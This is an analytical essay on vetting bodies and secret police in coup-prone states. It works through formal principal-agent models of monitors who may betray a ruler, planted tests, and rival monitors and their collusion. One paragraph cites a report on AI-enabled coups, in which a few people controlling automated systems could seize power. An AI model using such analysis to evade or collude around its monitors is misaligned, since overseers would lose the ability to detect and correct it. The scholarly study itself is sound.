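# Vetting Bodies as Centres of Power in Coup-Prone States

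## What a vetting body is and why it can threaten the ruler it protects

A vetting body is an organisation that screens other state personnel and can block, remove or report them. Some vetting bodies are branches of the army, some belong to a ruling party, and some answer only to the ruler. In a state whose ruler fears a coup, the body that decides which officers are loyal also decides who surrounds the ruler. The ruler needs it because nobody can judge several thousand officers in person, and for the same reason has to take much of what it reports on trust.

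A coup is an illegal, overt attempt by the military or other state insiders to remove the sitting executive. (In a self-coup, by contrast, a leader already in office illegally seizes extra power.) Edward Luttwak's 1969 handbook on coups describes how a small group infiltrates a critical part of the state apparatus and uses it to cut the government off from the rest. A security service fits that description about as well as an armoured brigade does. Rulers have good reason to worry about coups. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites a count in which they caused more than two-thirds of the extraconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

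Coup-proofing covers whatever a ruler does to make a coup less likely, or less likely to succeed. A much-cited list of such measures comes from Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, who compared Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Syria had gone through fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970; Hafez al-Asad, who took power in the last of them, was still there when Quinlivan wrote. The three regimes shared five practices:

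1. They gave the posts that matter most in a coup to people with family, ethnic or religious ties to the ruler, and applied looser standards elsewhere.
2. They built an armed force parallel to the regular army.
3. They ran several internal security agencies with overlapping jurisdictions, which watched the army and one another and reported to the leadership through separate channels.
4. They encouraged technical expertise in the regular army.
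5. They found the money for all of this.

Quinlivan argues that the fourth item, a skilled army, makes a coup harder to keep secret, even though skill ought to make officers better at carrying one out. Skilled officers know how much force an operation takes. They see the parallel units they might have to fight and conclude that they need more units of their own. They then have to bring in more conspirators and send more messages, and any conspirator or message may give them away.

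Vetting belongs most obviously to the third item, but the others also depend on it, because a regime quickly runs out of trusted kin and then has to screen strangers. The Alawites, Asad's own community, made up about 12 per cent of Syria's population. Quinlivan calculates that if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, they would have supplied 13.7 men per 1,000 inhabitants. Forces holding down an internal conflict may need 20. Iraq ran into the same limit when it enlarged its Republican Guard, the parallel army, from about seven brigades in 1986 to twenty-eight. Saddam Hussein's circle from the town of Tikrit could not fill that many places, so the Guard recruited from other communities and needed new ways of screening the men.

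### Secret police and other vetting bodies

Researchers have studied secret police more than any other kind of vetting body. Secret police are autonomous internal security agencies that use both intelligence work and violence against political opponents. *Preventing Dissent* (Choulis, Escribà-Folch and Mehrl, 2024) defines them by five criteria. The agency must target political opponents, answer directly to the autocratic leader and not to another security agency, keep its members and operations secret, specialise in domestic political intelligence and surveillance, and practise violent policing such as arbitrary arrest, torture and disappearances. The definition excludes military intelligence services, even those that meet some of the criteria.

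That exclusion matters because the two categories only partly overlap. An army counterintelligence command that clears officers for promotion is a vetting body but does not count as secret police. An agency that hunts dissidents and has no say over state personnel may count as secret police without vetting anybody. Figures on secret police are therefore an imperfect guide to how common vetting bodies are. *Guardians of the Regime* (Mehrl, Pfander and colleagues, 2025) reports that secret police existed in fewer than a third of non-democracies from 1950 to 2018, with only 31 foundings in 29 countries. Lack of money and of personal power explains part of this. Mehrl and his co-authors also list the threat from the new agency itself among the things a dictator has to weigh.

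### What a vetting body accumulates

A vetting body's task is to find disloyal people. In doing so, it gathers four resources: files, informers and intercepts, powers of arrest and interrogation, and a veto over appointments. All four help it stop a plot against the ruler, but they would also be useful in carrying one out.

Files make screening routine. Iraq's Baath Party kept dossiers that recorded each member's tribal associations. Quinlivan relates that Saddam Hussein used them to put trusted associates in key positions and sideline men of suspect loyalty. This was coup-proofing, but Saddam was not yet the ruler. Ahmad Hasan al-Bakr was president until Saddam replaced him in 1979. An investigator with a record of officers' kin, debts and grievances can identify those the ruler has reason to distrust, but if he is disloyal, he can use the same record to recruit plotters. Loyal or not, he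 can also use it for blackmail. Romania's secret police, the Securitate, dropped charges against offenders who agreed to inform, and a security chief could offer a general a similar bargain.

Informers and intercepts can catch plotters during recruitment, the weakest point of any conspiracy. *The Shield & Sword of the State?* (Choulis 2021), using figures from earlier histories, reports that the Securitate's network grew from 42,187 informers in 1951 to around 450,000 in 1989. In some branches of the Soviet army, one serviceman in three informed for the KGB. At that rate, if every informer reported, a plotter who approached five men at random would have a (2/3)⁵, or about 13 per cent, chance of not being reported by an informer. Real plotters choose their contacts more carefully, but they can still fail at this stage. In 1965, Bulgaria's secret police intercepted the communications of hardline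 senior officers and arrested them before they could act.

A security chief who plots a coup is in a different position from other plotters, because the informers report to the chief. The chief can sound out a colonel under the pretence of testing the colonel's loyalty and, if the colonel objects, say that the colonel has passed the test. The chief also learns of other people's plots early, and can choose whether to break one up, join it or let it run.

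Powers of arrest and interrogation let the service act on what it learns. In 1973 the Greek junta's military police uncovered a plot among naval officers and detained them before they could carry it out. Interrogators can extract more names, and fear of interrogation deters other officers from joining a plot. But the same powers would also help the service stage a coup itself. Coup organisers must neutralise the commanders who would defend the ruler, and army plotters usually have to do so by open force, in a few hours, against people with troops of their own. A vetting body already has cells and investigators, and those around it are used to seeing officers taken away without explanation. Chun Doo-hwan headed the South Korean military's security command when he seized power in 1979.

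The appointment veto is the power to block a person's appointment or promotion, either formally or through an adverse report. In East Germany, career advancement depended on vetting by the Stasi, the secret police, and a sign of anti-government activity could end a career. A ruler can use such a veto to keep doubtful officers away from the units nearest the capital. Of the four resources, the veto is the slowest to turn against the ruler, and its misuse is probably the hardest to detect. A security chief who blocks one or two candidates in every round of promotions will, after ten years, have greatly influenced who commands the capital's garrison without ever having nominated anybody. Each adverse report looks like diligence, and the ruler meets the officers who passed but has little means of comparing them with those who did not. The vetting body may also be free from outside vetting itself.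 Choulis notes that the NKVD, the Soviet secret police under Stalin, had full autonomy over its own appointments while it watched everyone else.

### How this differs from a presidential guard

The other main protection against a coup is a counterweight, an armed force such as a presidential guard that a ruler keeps outside the regular military to resist one. Choulis distinguishes counterweights from secret police by the stage at which each acts. A guard makes a coup riskier to carry out, because the plotters must expect to fight it. In Gabon, Omar Bongo's presidential guard had more troops and better equipment than the regular army. Secret police intervene earlier, while the plotters are still planning and recruiting. A guard cannot do this because it has no spies across the state apparatus.

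A guard can also turn on the ruler, but the ruler can count its brigades and match them with others. When Hafez al-Asad fell ill in late 1983, his brother Rifaat commanded the Defense Companies, four brigades that made up the largest force in Damascus. Asad came to suspect that Rifaat meant to succeed him, and brought in the Special Forces and parts of an armoured division to reinforce the Republican Guard. The two sides faced each other for weeks in early 1984 until Rifaat backed down. He later went into exile in Geneva. A disloyal vetting body is harder to size up because the ruler has to find out who is loyal, how far the disaffection has spread and whom to send against it, and he normally relies on the vetting body for those answers.

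Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) argue in *Double-Edged Swords* that a dictator who fully controls internal security gains an advantage over the rest of the elite in information and capacity for violence. By the same logic, anyone else who gains control of internal security gains that advantage over the dictator.

A vetting body can also threaten the ruler by doing nothing. Quinlivan observes that a regime has to fear the army's active opposition, but can fall if the security services merely fail to do their work. A guard that defects has to move troops, whereas a security chief who wants someone else's coup to succeed need only withhold a report, and the lapse will later look like incompetence. A security chief can also attempt a coup himself. In June 1973 Nazim Kzar, then Iraq's only security chief, led one that nearly succeeded despite poor organisation and little political support, which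 Quinlivan attributes to Kzar's position.

Choulis argues, however, that secret police rarely disobey, because dictators staff them with people who have few prospects elsewhere (Czechoslovakia's recruited mainly blue-collar workers) and because agents can expect punishment for their violence if the regime collapses. Agents do have reason to fear a collapse. When Kurdish rebels captured an Iraqi prison that 300 secret policemen and guards were defending, none of the defenders survived. But this fear does much less to bind agents to a particular ruler, since they keep their jobs and the files stay closed if their own chief takes over. The argument about poor prospects also fits ordinary agents far better than their chief, who has plenty of options. And a service can gain at the ruler's expense without a coup. *Preventive Repression* (Dragu and Przeworski 2018) models the incentives of security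 agents and includes the case in which they use political influence to take a larger share of the benefits of power.

### The guardianship dilemma and the regress

All of this is a version of the guardianship dilemma, in which a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove that ruler. Weakening the force makes it less of a threat to the ruler but also less able to protect the ruler from others.

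McMahon and Slantchev think the dilemma is too pessimistic when stated so baldly. Their guardian is a general whose army exists to meet some threat from outside the government. A general who topples the ruler still has to face that threat afterwards, so a grave threat is a reason to stay loyal. A ruler who knows how grave it is can also adjust the army's resources and the general's rewards until the general is better off staying loyal. This scheme breaks down when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does, and the dilemma grows with the gap in their knowledge. A ruler who underestimates the threat ends up with an army that is loyal but too weak, while one who overestimates it ends up with an army that has enough strength to rebel and less reason not to.

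McMahon and Slantchev wrote about armies, but their condition, that the guardian knows more about the threat than the ruler does, also fits vetting bodies rather well. An army may or may not have this advantage, whereas a ruler employs a vetting body because it knows more about disloyalty inside the state than the ruler can.

The natural remedy is to have someone check the vetting body, but that checker needs checking too. The economist Leonid Hurwicz discussed this regress in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). Each level of guardians needs another to guard it, but, as he put it, "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". He thought the chain could end in several ways. Free voters can dismiss the supervisors at the top. Some officials, whom he called intervenors, follow the rules out of conviction and have the standing to make others follow them. Guards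 can also watch one another in a circle, where the first watches both the treasure and the third guard, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second.

A ruler who fears a coup can make only limited use of these. Most such rulers do not submit to free elections. Honest officials would help, but finding them is the job the ruler gave the vetting body. The remaining option is the circle, in which guards watch one another, and it is close to the third item on Quinlivan's list. Hurwicz attached the condition that the watching must succeed in producing truthful behaviour. Three guards who agree to split the treasure can watch one another indefinitely without meeting that condition.

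The problem of who vets the vetters matters more if automation reduces the number of people a usurper needs. *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, points out that even dictators now depend on soldiers and civil servants. If a few people controlled automated systems that did this work, whoever vetted those few might need hardly anyone else to take power.

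## Formal models of a single monitor who may turn on the ruler

Economists and political scientists often model a ruler and a security chief as a principal and an agent with different interests. The principal hires and pays the agent but cannot see everything he does. An agent whose job is to watch other people is called a monitor. If the monitor is the head of a vetting body and he learns of a plot against the ruler, he can report it or join it.

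### The price of loyalty

A monitor who cares only about his own gain reports the plot only if

w + δV ≥ pB − (1 − p)L

The left side is what he keeps by reporting, which is his pay w plus the discounted value of staying in his post. The factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, scales down the post's value V because later income is worth less to him and may never come. The right side is what he can expect from joining the coup. If he joins, it succeeds with probability p and brings him a prize B. Otherwise it fails and he suffers a punishment L.

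The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from a study. If B is 100, L is 50 and p is 0.2, joining the plot is worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 50 = −20, so the monitor would report it even if his job paid nothing. If the ruler then gives him arrest powers and an appointment veto, and these raise p to 0.6, joining is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40. His pay and prospects must now be worth at least 40 to keep him loyal. The powers that help him defeat other people's coups therefore also increase what the ruler must offer him.

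The right side equals p(B + L) − L. Joining therefore has a positive value once p exceeds L/(B + L), which is one third here, and every further tenth of probability adds 15 to the price of loyalty. A given increase in punishment deters less as the monitor grows stronger. To make joining worthless, L would have to rise from 50 to 150 at p = 0.6 and to 900 at p = 0.9, which is more than rulers can impose.

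The left side can also fall. Suppose the monitor's pay is 10 and the future value of his post, V, is 50. With δ at 0.9, loyalty brings him 55, more than the 40 he would get by changing sides. If the ruler falls ill and δ drops to 0.5, loyalty brings him only 35, and he changes sides although nobody has offered him anything new. A rumour that the ruler means to replace him has the same effect, because it reduces V to zero. A ruler who shows that he suspects a monitor can therefore make him disloyal.

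The condition leaves out a third choice, staying silent. A silent monitor probably keeps his job if the coup fails, and the new rulers owe him a favour if it succeeds. Pay high enough to keep him from joining the plot may therefore be too low to make him report it. The condition also assumes that the monitor knows p and that the ruler knows enough to set the right pay. The published models differ mostly in which of these gaps they fill.

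### Agents who divert effort

Dragu and Przeworski model a ruler and a security agent who is tempted to neglect the ruler's protection to enrich himself. The ruler moves first and decides what fraction R of the regime's resources to spend on protection and what share s of the remainder to give the agent. The agent then decides how much of R to spend on protecting the ruler. That amount, x, is also the probability that the ruler survives. The agent diverts the rest, R − x, to his own ends.

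The monitor can secretly serve himself at the ruler's risk in two ways, which economists would call two types of moral hazard. Under "politics", he uses his influence to take a larger share of the benefits of power, which reduces the ruler's share. Under "corruption", he makes money in ways that leave the ruler's share alone. Dragu and Przeworski find that corruption is worse for the ruler than politics, even though somebody else pays for it.

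When politics is the only temptation, the agent's expected payoff is x(s + R − x)(1 − R). He gains nothing by diverting resources as long as s is at least R, and the ruler does best by setting both at one third. The agent then spends everything on protection, and the ruler survives with probability one third.

In the appendix to *Preventive Repression*, Dragu and Przeworski also let the agent choose corruption, which returns γ on each unit he diverts. A unit diverted to politics instead wins him a share of the resources left after protection, worth 1 − R, or two thirds at the ruler's best offer. Corruption therefore makes no difference until γ exceeds two thirds. Above that level, the ruler has to protect himself by giving the agent less to steal. When γ reaches 1, the ruler spends only a quarter of the resources on protection and survives with probability one quarter. His expected payoff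 falls from 0.148 to 0.125 and the agent's from 0.074 to 0.063. The agent would be better off if he could promise to stay honest, but the ruler would have no reason to believe him.

In both versions the agent diverts nothing, and the damage comes from the ruler's precautions. In a later model from *Strength in Numbers?* (Dragu and Gieczewski, 2024), security spending rises and repressive capacity falls as corruption and other agency problems in the services get worse. A large security budget is therefore weak evidence that a ruler is well protected.

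The main result of Dragu and Przeworski's model depends on the assumption that everything the agent earns requires the ruler's survival. "Politics" in the model means extracting more from a ruler who stays in office. The agent cannot take the ruler's place and gets nothing if the ruler falls, so B in the loyalty condition is zero.

Dragu and Przeworski do not restore the agent's prize for the ruler's fall, but its effect is easy to calculate. Under the ruler's best offer, the agent earns about 0.22 if the ruler survives. Suppose he would earn 0.1 if the ruler fell, perhaps because the plotters would keep him on. His best choice of protection then drops from 0.33 to about 0.26, unless the ruler improves the offer. If the fall were worth 0.44 to him, he would provide no protection. The finding that politics does less harm than corruption thus applies to security chiefs who can press the ruler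 for more but have nothing to gain from his removal.

### Duller monitors or weaker ones

Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011) explains why a ruler might prefer a mediocre subordinate. In the model, a dictator faces an outside enemy of unknown strength and chooses how competent a vizier, or chief agent, to hire. The vizier learns something about the enemy, then decides whether to serve the dictator or betray him. A competent vizier is better at telling weak enemies from strong ones, and so at judging when betrayal will benefit him. A less competent one is more likely to stay loyal and costs less to keep. The dictator still avoids hiring a wholly incompetent vizier, because one who cannot tell enemies apart wastes resources on the wrong ones.

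The loyalty condition gives a rough estimate of how much less the ruler must offer a monitor who cannot judge a plot's chances. In an example with B still at 100 and L at 50, half of all plots would succeed with probability 0.2 if the monitor joined, and the other half with probability 0.6. A monitor who can tell the two kinds apart will join the promising ones unless loyalty brings him at least 40. One who cannot will go by the average probability, 0.4, and stay loyal for 10. The ruler can therefore offer him three quarters less, but he will investigate hopeless plots as hard as dangerous ones.

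One of the model's authors called it a "toy model" in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013) and compared it to the models of the atom taught in school physics, which give a rough idea of how things work but are often no use for precise estimates. The same limits apply to the other models here, and even more to the invented numbers.

McMahon and Slantchev object more specifically that competence in Egorov and Sonin's model has nothing to do with the ability to defeat the enemy. If a less competent vizier is also more likely to lose, the dictator has much less reason to save money by hiring one. In McMahon and Slantchev's own model, competence costs the ruler nothing, while troops and weapons cost money. The ruler therefore always hires the most competent general available and, if he looks dangerous, gives him a smaller army. As evidence, they examine what happened to Saddam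 Hussein's senior officers after the Iran-Iraq War.

Their remedy is harder to apply to a vetting body than to an army. A ruler can take away a general's tanks without impairing his judgement, but a security chief's judgement depends on his files and informers. Without them, even a talented chief becomes the dull monitor of Egorov and Sonin's model. He does not, however, need arrest powers or an appointment veto to detect a plot, so a ruler could keep an able investigator and let somebody else make arrests and decide promotions. That would bring in a second body, and with it the problems of models with several monitors.

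Egorov and Sonin assume that the dictator has a vizier and that the vizier cannot seize power himself. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach is working with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja on a model that drops both assumptions, and he describes its results in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*. In the model, a ruler meets a potential agent of random competence and decides whether to recruit him. The agent may later try to depose the ruler, and if he succeeds, he faces the same recruitment problem as ruler.

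This leads to three kinds of regime. Some rulers take no permanent right-hand man, because the share of power they would have to give up to prevent a coup is worth more to them than his help. This is likely when the ruler is too incompetent to be confident of winning a power struggle, or when power is very lucrative. Gehlbach's example is Idi Amin, who often served as his own minister of defence. Most rulers who recruit a deputy choose a man of middling ability, as Stalin did with Molotov. A very able ruler can risk appointing a very able deputy, and Gehlbach cites Kemal Atatürk and İsmet İnönü, a pairing he regards as exceptional.

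These results fit the loyalty condition well. B is large when power is lucrative, and p is high when the ruler is incompetent. Both raise the price of a monitor, so rulers who are bad at judging people and holding on to power are the least able to afford a good monitor, even though they need one most.

A ruler does not always choose the ability of his agents freely, because officers' career pressures may also affect who takes the job. Mehrl and colleagues cite research on the career pressures that pushed officers into Argentina's Battalion 601, a secret police unit.

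### When an outside threat keeps the guardian loyal

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a grave outside threat can keep a general loyal. The ruler chooses the general's social group, his competence and the size of his army. The general then stages a coup or stays loyal, and whoever holds power afterwards faces the threat, which may be foreign or domestic. A force of strength S defeats an opponent of strength T with probability S/(S + T), and the ruler's palace defences have strength 1. Ruling the country is worth 1 to the general, loyalty is worth a smaller amount b that depends on how privileged his group is, and he loses c by attempting a coup.

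A loyal general collects b only if he then defeats the outside threat, so loyalty is worth

b × S/(S + T)

A rebel has to win twice, first against the palace and then against the same threat:

S/(S + 1) × S/(S + T) − c

McMahon and Slantchev set b at 0.25 and c at 0.30 in their graphs. With these values, if a general of strength 4 faces a threat of 1, loyalty is worth 0.20 to him and a coup 0.34, so he rebels. If the threat is 4, loyalty is worth 0.125 and a coup 0.10, so he stays loyal. The switch comes at a threat of about 3.3. A larger threat reduces the value of both choices, but it reduces the value of a coup more because a usurper has more to lose, while the cost of the coup stays the same.

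A ruler who knows the size of the threat can work this out too. With a general as competent as the one in the graphs, a ruler facing a threat of 4 does best to build a force of strength 4, which is also safe. Against a threat of 1, the best force would have a strength of 3, but the general would use it against the ruler. The ruler therefore has to stop at about 2.2, which lowers the chance of beating the enemy from 75 to 69 per cent. No coup happens in either case. But if only the general can see the threat, a ruler who expects a threat of 4 and builds a force to match will face a rebellion if the threat turns out to be 1.

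McMahon and Slantchev cite two statistical studies that give this argument some support, since both found coups less likely during wars and international crises. They acknowledge that those studies offer other explanations, for example that an army at the front has fewer opportunities for a coup, and the correlation cannot show which explanation is right. They also mention Mali, where soldiers overthrew President Amadou Toumani Touré in March 2012 and the new government still had a Tuareg rebellion to fight. The case supports their premise that threats persist after coups. However, a serious rebellion did not keep the army loyal, which fits the model only if the soldiers thought the rebellion manageable or the coup very easy.

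The decisive assumption is that the enemy remains an enemy whoever rules. That is reasonable for a general facing a foreign army. But a vetting body exists largely to deal with disloyal people inside the state, and its chief can make allies of them. Once he joins them in a plot, the threat they pose no longer gives him a reason to stay loyal. An invading army or a popular rising still would, because he would have to face it himself after taking power.

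McMahon and Slantchev also fix the palace defences at 1 for convenience, and this matters little when the model is applied to an army. But a chief with an appointment veto has helped choose the officers who would have to stop him. If that lowers the palace's effective strength from 1 to 0.25 in the example above, the outside threat must exceed about 5.2, instead of 3.3, to keep him loyal. A threat of 4, which was enough to restrain the general, would then be too weak.

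### Ending the chain of guardians

All these models assume that someone will pay the rewards and carry out the punishments. McMahon and Slantchev note that much earlier work on armies traces the guardianship dilemma to rulers who cannot make credible promises to their guardians. A monitor who has just saved the ruler may wonder whether the ruler will still value him next year. Hurwicz asked more generally how rules can have any effect when the people who enforce them can break them too.

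Hurwicz starts from the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. He disagrees with economists who regard such an equilibrium as self-enforcing because nobody has a reason to deviate. The usual analysis covers only the moves that the rules permit and assumes there is machinery to deliver the promised outcomes, but real people also consider forbidden moves. He calls the game with all feasible moves, legal and illegal, the true game. Enforcement succeeds when its players find the illegal moves less attractive than the legal ones.

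The loyalty condition is a special case of this test, with the coup as the illegal move. It also offers one way to end the regress of guardians, because a monitor who gains more by reporting plots than by joining them needs no second monitor above him. Hurwicz warns that if everyone else is acting illegally, a normally law-abiding player may find it is not in his interest to obey the law. This applies strongly to coups, because a monitor who believes that the garrison has already changed sides will revise p upwards, and the pay that kept him loyal last month may no longer be enough.

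Hurwicz gives an example of a chain that ended through self-interest alone. Members of an agency were taking bribes and passing a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage on to theirs. Higher judicial officials set up a sting operation, and the corrupt members were soon arrested and faced prosecution. These officials were unelected, and Hurwicz does not suppose they were unusually honest. The operation advanced their careers and protected them from blame.

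The sting worked because the bribe-takers had no power over the people who set it up. If the target were a vetting body with its own detention cells and a veto over appointments, the officials planning the sting would need its approval for their next promotion, and its chief might have a file on each of them. Hurwicz's argument that the chain of guardians need not be infinite still holds, but his example depends on someone the last guardian can neither arrest nor dismiss.

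### Planted tests

Stings can also be a routine part of a monitor's job. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, considers a principal who needs a monitor to detect other people's violations but cannot see what the monitor sees. Careful monitoring takes effort, so a monitor on a flat wage may sit idle and report that all is well. Paying for each reported violation lets the monitor invent them. Rahman's solution is a contract under which the principal secretly arranges a few violations, for which it already knows the right answer, and rewards the monitor for reporting them.

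In a simplified version with invented numbers, a ruler asks a monitor to check officers for forbidden contacts, and each proper check costs the monitor 1. In 2 per cent of cases, the ruler has secretly told the officer to make such a contact. The monitor earns a large reward if he reports a planted contact and a small payment if he clears an officer who had no instructions.

A lazy monitor who clears everybody loses the large reward, and one who accuses everybody loses the small payments. Honest checking beats both if the large reward is at least 1/0.02 = 50 and the small payment is at least 1/0.98, or about 1.02. Rarer tests need larger rewards, so if only one case in a thousand were a test, the large reward would have to be at least 1,000. The monitor also has a reason to report genuine violations as long as they are rare, because he cannot tell them from planted ones.

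The drawback is that the principal never gets perfect obedience, because the scheme depends on some violations. Rahman calls the result virtual enforcement, meaning that people almost always follow the rule and the exceptions can be very rare. Rahman also works out exactly when this kind of contract can give a monitor the right incentives.

The monitor in this theory can be lazy or dishonest, but cannot remove the principal. If he could, planted tests would still deter him to some extent, because an invitation to join a coup may itself be a test. If a fraction τ of such invitations come secretly from the ruler, joining succeeds with probability (1 − τ)p instead of p. In the first example, where p was 0.6 and joining was worth 40, its value falls to 17.5 if one invitation in four is false, and to zero if four in nine are. Real plots are rare, so the ruler might need only a few false invitations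 to reach such shares.

The protection covers only plots that other people bring to the monitor. If he starts one himself, he knows that it is real. He may worry that the colonel he approaches works secretly for the ruler, but he is trained to identify such people. The ruler can learn little about this risk from the monitor's past test results. A monitor who plans to betray the ruler once, when the chances are good, still has good reason to pass every test, because passing earns him rewards and persuades the ruler to trust him with more power.

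The reward is also less secure than in Rahman's theory, where the monitor can rely on the contract. A ruler can promise a fortune for reporting a plot, but the promise works only if the monitor believes the ruler will pay once the danger has passed. A monitor who takes over the treasury does not have to rely on that promise.

To test the monitor with a false conspiracy, the ruler needs officers who can play their parts convincingly and keep the secret from the monitor, who is the best-informed man in the country. If the monitor's own service cleared those officers for their posts, he may learn which invitations are false, and τ then falls to zero for the genuine ones. The ruler therefore needs at least a few people whom the monitor did not select and cannot punish, and a way of judging them that does not depend on the monitor's files.

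## The logic of setting several vetting bodies against one another

A ruler who wants to test his security chief needs people whom the chief did not select and cannot punish. Rulers usually get them by founding a second vetting body. Political scientists call it counterbalancing when a ruler sets state forces or agencies against one another so that none can act alone. A second vetting body gives the ruler another chance of catching a disloyal officer. Its chief also has a reason to expose the first chief, and a plotter has to secure the silence of both bodies. These advantages depend on the two bodies being independent, which is much harder to achieve than creating a second body.

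### Another chance of detection

Suppose that three bodies screen every candidate for a sensitive post. Each catches 80 per cent of disloyal candidates and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of loyal ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. (The numbers are again invented.) If all three must approve, 0.8 per cent of disloyal candidates pass (0.2³ = 0.008), compared with 20 per cent under a single body. But the three bodies together also reject about 14.3 per cent of loyal candidates (1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.143).

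The ruler could instead exclude a candidate only when at least two bodies object. A disloyal candidate then passes if at most one body objects, which has a probability of 0.2³ + 3 × 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.104, or 10.4 per cent. The bodies turn away only 0.7 per cent of loyal candidates.

Which rule is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Drawing on work by Sah and Stiglitz, Laffont (2000) finds in *Multiregulation and Development* that when bad projects are common and cause large losses, it is better to require approval from two officials than to let either one approve a project alone. The same reasoning applies to the three vetting bodies. If 20 of 1,000 candidates are disloyal, the unanimity rule keeps out about two more of them than the two-objection rule does, but also rejects about 133 more loyal candidates. The unanimity rule is therefore worth using only if a disloyal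 officer does at least 69 times as much harm as a loyal one does good. That could well be true of the commander of the capital's garrison, but it is unlikely to be true of a quartermaster in a border province.

### A rival with a reason to report

A vetting body may make mistakes at a fixed rate, as assumed so far, but a security chief can also lie. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) is the starting point for economic models of this problem. In the model, an employer hires a supervisor to watch a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of something the worker wants to hide from the employer, such as that the job is easier than it looks. He cannot forge such proof, but he can hide it, and the worker will pay him to do so. To prevent this, the employer has to make an honest report worth at least as much to the supervisor as the bribe. A ruler with one security chief would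 likewise have to match whatever the plotters could offer for the chief's silence.

*A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) considers adding a second supervisor, which Tirole did not. The two supervisors check the same person at the same time, and both learn the truth and have evidence for it. If both lie, each keeps a bribe B. If only one lies, the principal punishes him by P and pays the other a reward R. If both tell the truth, neither gets anything extra. When P is at least B and R is larger than B, neither supervisor can gain by lying, whatever the other does.

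Suppose a general stands to lose 10 million if his secret comes out. He would pay a single supervisor up to 10 million to hide it, so the ruler would have to offer the supervisor the same. With two supervisors, the general must bribe both and can afford only 5 million each. A punishment worth 5 million and a reward slightly above that are then enough to keep both supervisors honest. The ruler does not have to pay the reward, because it is due only when one supervisor exposes the other's lie, and neither lies.

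Fully investigating everybody twice is expensive, so Kofman and Lawarrée also ask whether the second investigation could take place only some of the time. Collusion survives if the principal always tells the supervisors their positions or never does, but it breaks down if he tells the second supervisor only sometimes and the person under investigation does not know whether he has. A second supervisor who knows his position also knows that the first supervisor has taken a bribe and that he can earn a reward by exposing him, so he demands more than the person under investigation can profitably pay after the first bribe. A ruler could copy this by sending a few cleared files to a rival body and occasionally revealing that another body has already cleared them.

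A rival who might report a plot also changes the loyalty condition for a chief considering joining a coup. In the earlier example, the chief valued success at 100 and failure at −50, so a coup with a 60 per cent chance of success was worth 40 to him. If a rival body would report the plot half the time, the chance of success falls to 30 per cent. Joining is then worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 50 = −5, and the chief stays loyal without extra pay.

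Kofman and Lawarrée note that their scheme works only if the supervisors cannot communicate, and that collusion becomes more likely when the same supervisors meet repeatedly. Two security chiefs who have served the same ruler for ten years probably know each other well. The scheme also relies on the principal still being in power to impose the punishment, and the ruler will not be if both chiefs join a successful coup.

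### A higher price for collusion

Plotters who fear a rival body can try to recruit its chief, but they then have to share the prize. If two chiefs split the 100 equally and the chance of success stays at 60 per cent, joining is worth 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 50 = 10 to each. The ruler can keep both loyal for a total of 20, half of what he had to pay the single chief. But with both bodies in the plot, few people are left to discover it. If the chance of success therefore rises to 90 per cent, joining is worth 40 to each chief, and the ruler has to pay 80 in total, twice what he had to pay the single chief.

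Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, study the more favourable case, in which the regulators do not collude with one another. They show that a government can protect itself from corrupt regulators by splitting regulatory tasks and the means of monitoring among several of them, even if none of them is honest. Competition between the regulators makes it cheaper for the government to prevent corrupt deals with the firm they regulate.

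In a related model from Laffont's draft, written with Mathieu Meleu, a firm profits from hiding its true costs. Two regulators investigate separately, and each may find proof. A regulator who finds it could sell his silence, but he does not know whether his colleague has found it too. If the colleague has, and reports it, that silence is worth nothing. The bribe is therefore worth taking only when the colleague has found nothing, so the government has to outbid the firm only for those cases.

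Using separate regulators can save the government a lot of money. If each regulator independently finds proof 80 per cent of the time, both find it in 64 per cent of cases and exactly one does in 32 per cent. A single office running both investigations would have proof in 96 per cent of cases, and the government would have to pay it to stay honest in all of them. With separate regulators, the government has to pay only when exactly one has proof, so the expected bill for the same secret falls by two thirds. The saving disappears if the regulators can share their findings before deciding whether to take a bribe, because when both have proof they can sell their silence together, and the government has to outbid the firm in those cases too.

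Laffont's model also shows a drawback to having rival bodies look in different places. If both regulators always find the same proof, each knows that the other has it, and neither can sell his silence. They are then perfect checks on each other, but together they find no more than one of them would alone, 80 per cent instead of 96. Overlapping sources thus make it harder for either body to hide what it has found, but more likely that both will miss the same thing. A ruler whose main fear is a corrupt security chief should therefore want a good deal of overlap, such as Quinlivan found in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria.

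The main weakness of such models, as Laffont points out, is the assumption that the regulators do not collude. If they collude perfectly, the government in effect has only one regulator. He suggests giving them different information, so that neither can be sure what the other knows and bargaining becomes harder. He also finds that poor countries have more to gain from separation but would have to pay more to prevent collusion. His subject is public utilities, but the same is probably true of many coup-prone states.

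### When all the bodies fail together

A common-cause failure is the failure of several checks at once for one shared reason. In the three-body example, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the bodies collude, or all rely on one bad source, and let every disloyal candidate through. Under the unanimity rule, the share of disloyal candidates who pass becomes

0.9 × 0.008 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.107

If three vetting bodies each miss 20 per cent of disloyal candidates and their errors are independent, 0.8 per cent of those candidates get past all three. Adding a 10 per cent chance of a common failure, in which every body misses the candidate, raises the figure to 10.7 per cent, and about 93 per cent of those who get through do so because of the common failure. A fourth body would reduce the figure only to 10.1 per cent, and no number of further bodies could bring it below 10. Two bodies with a 5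 per cent chance of common failure would let through 8.8 per cent, fewer than any number of bodies with a 10 per cent chance. Once there are two or three bodies, their independence matters more than their number.

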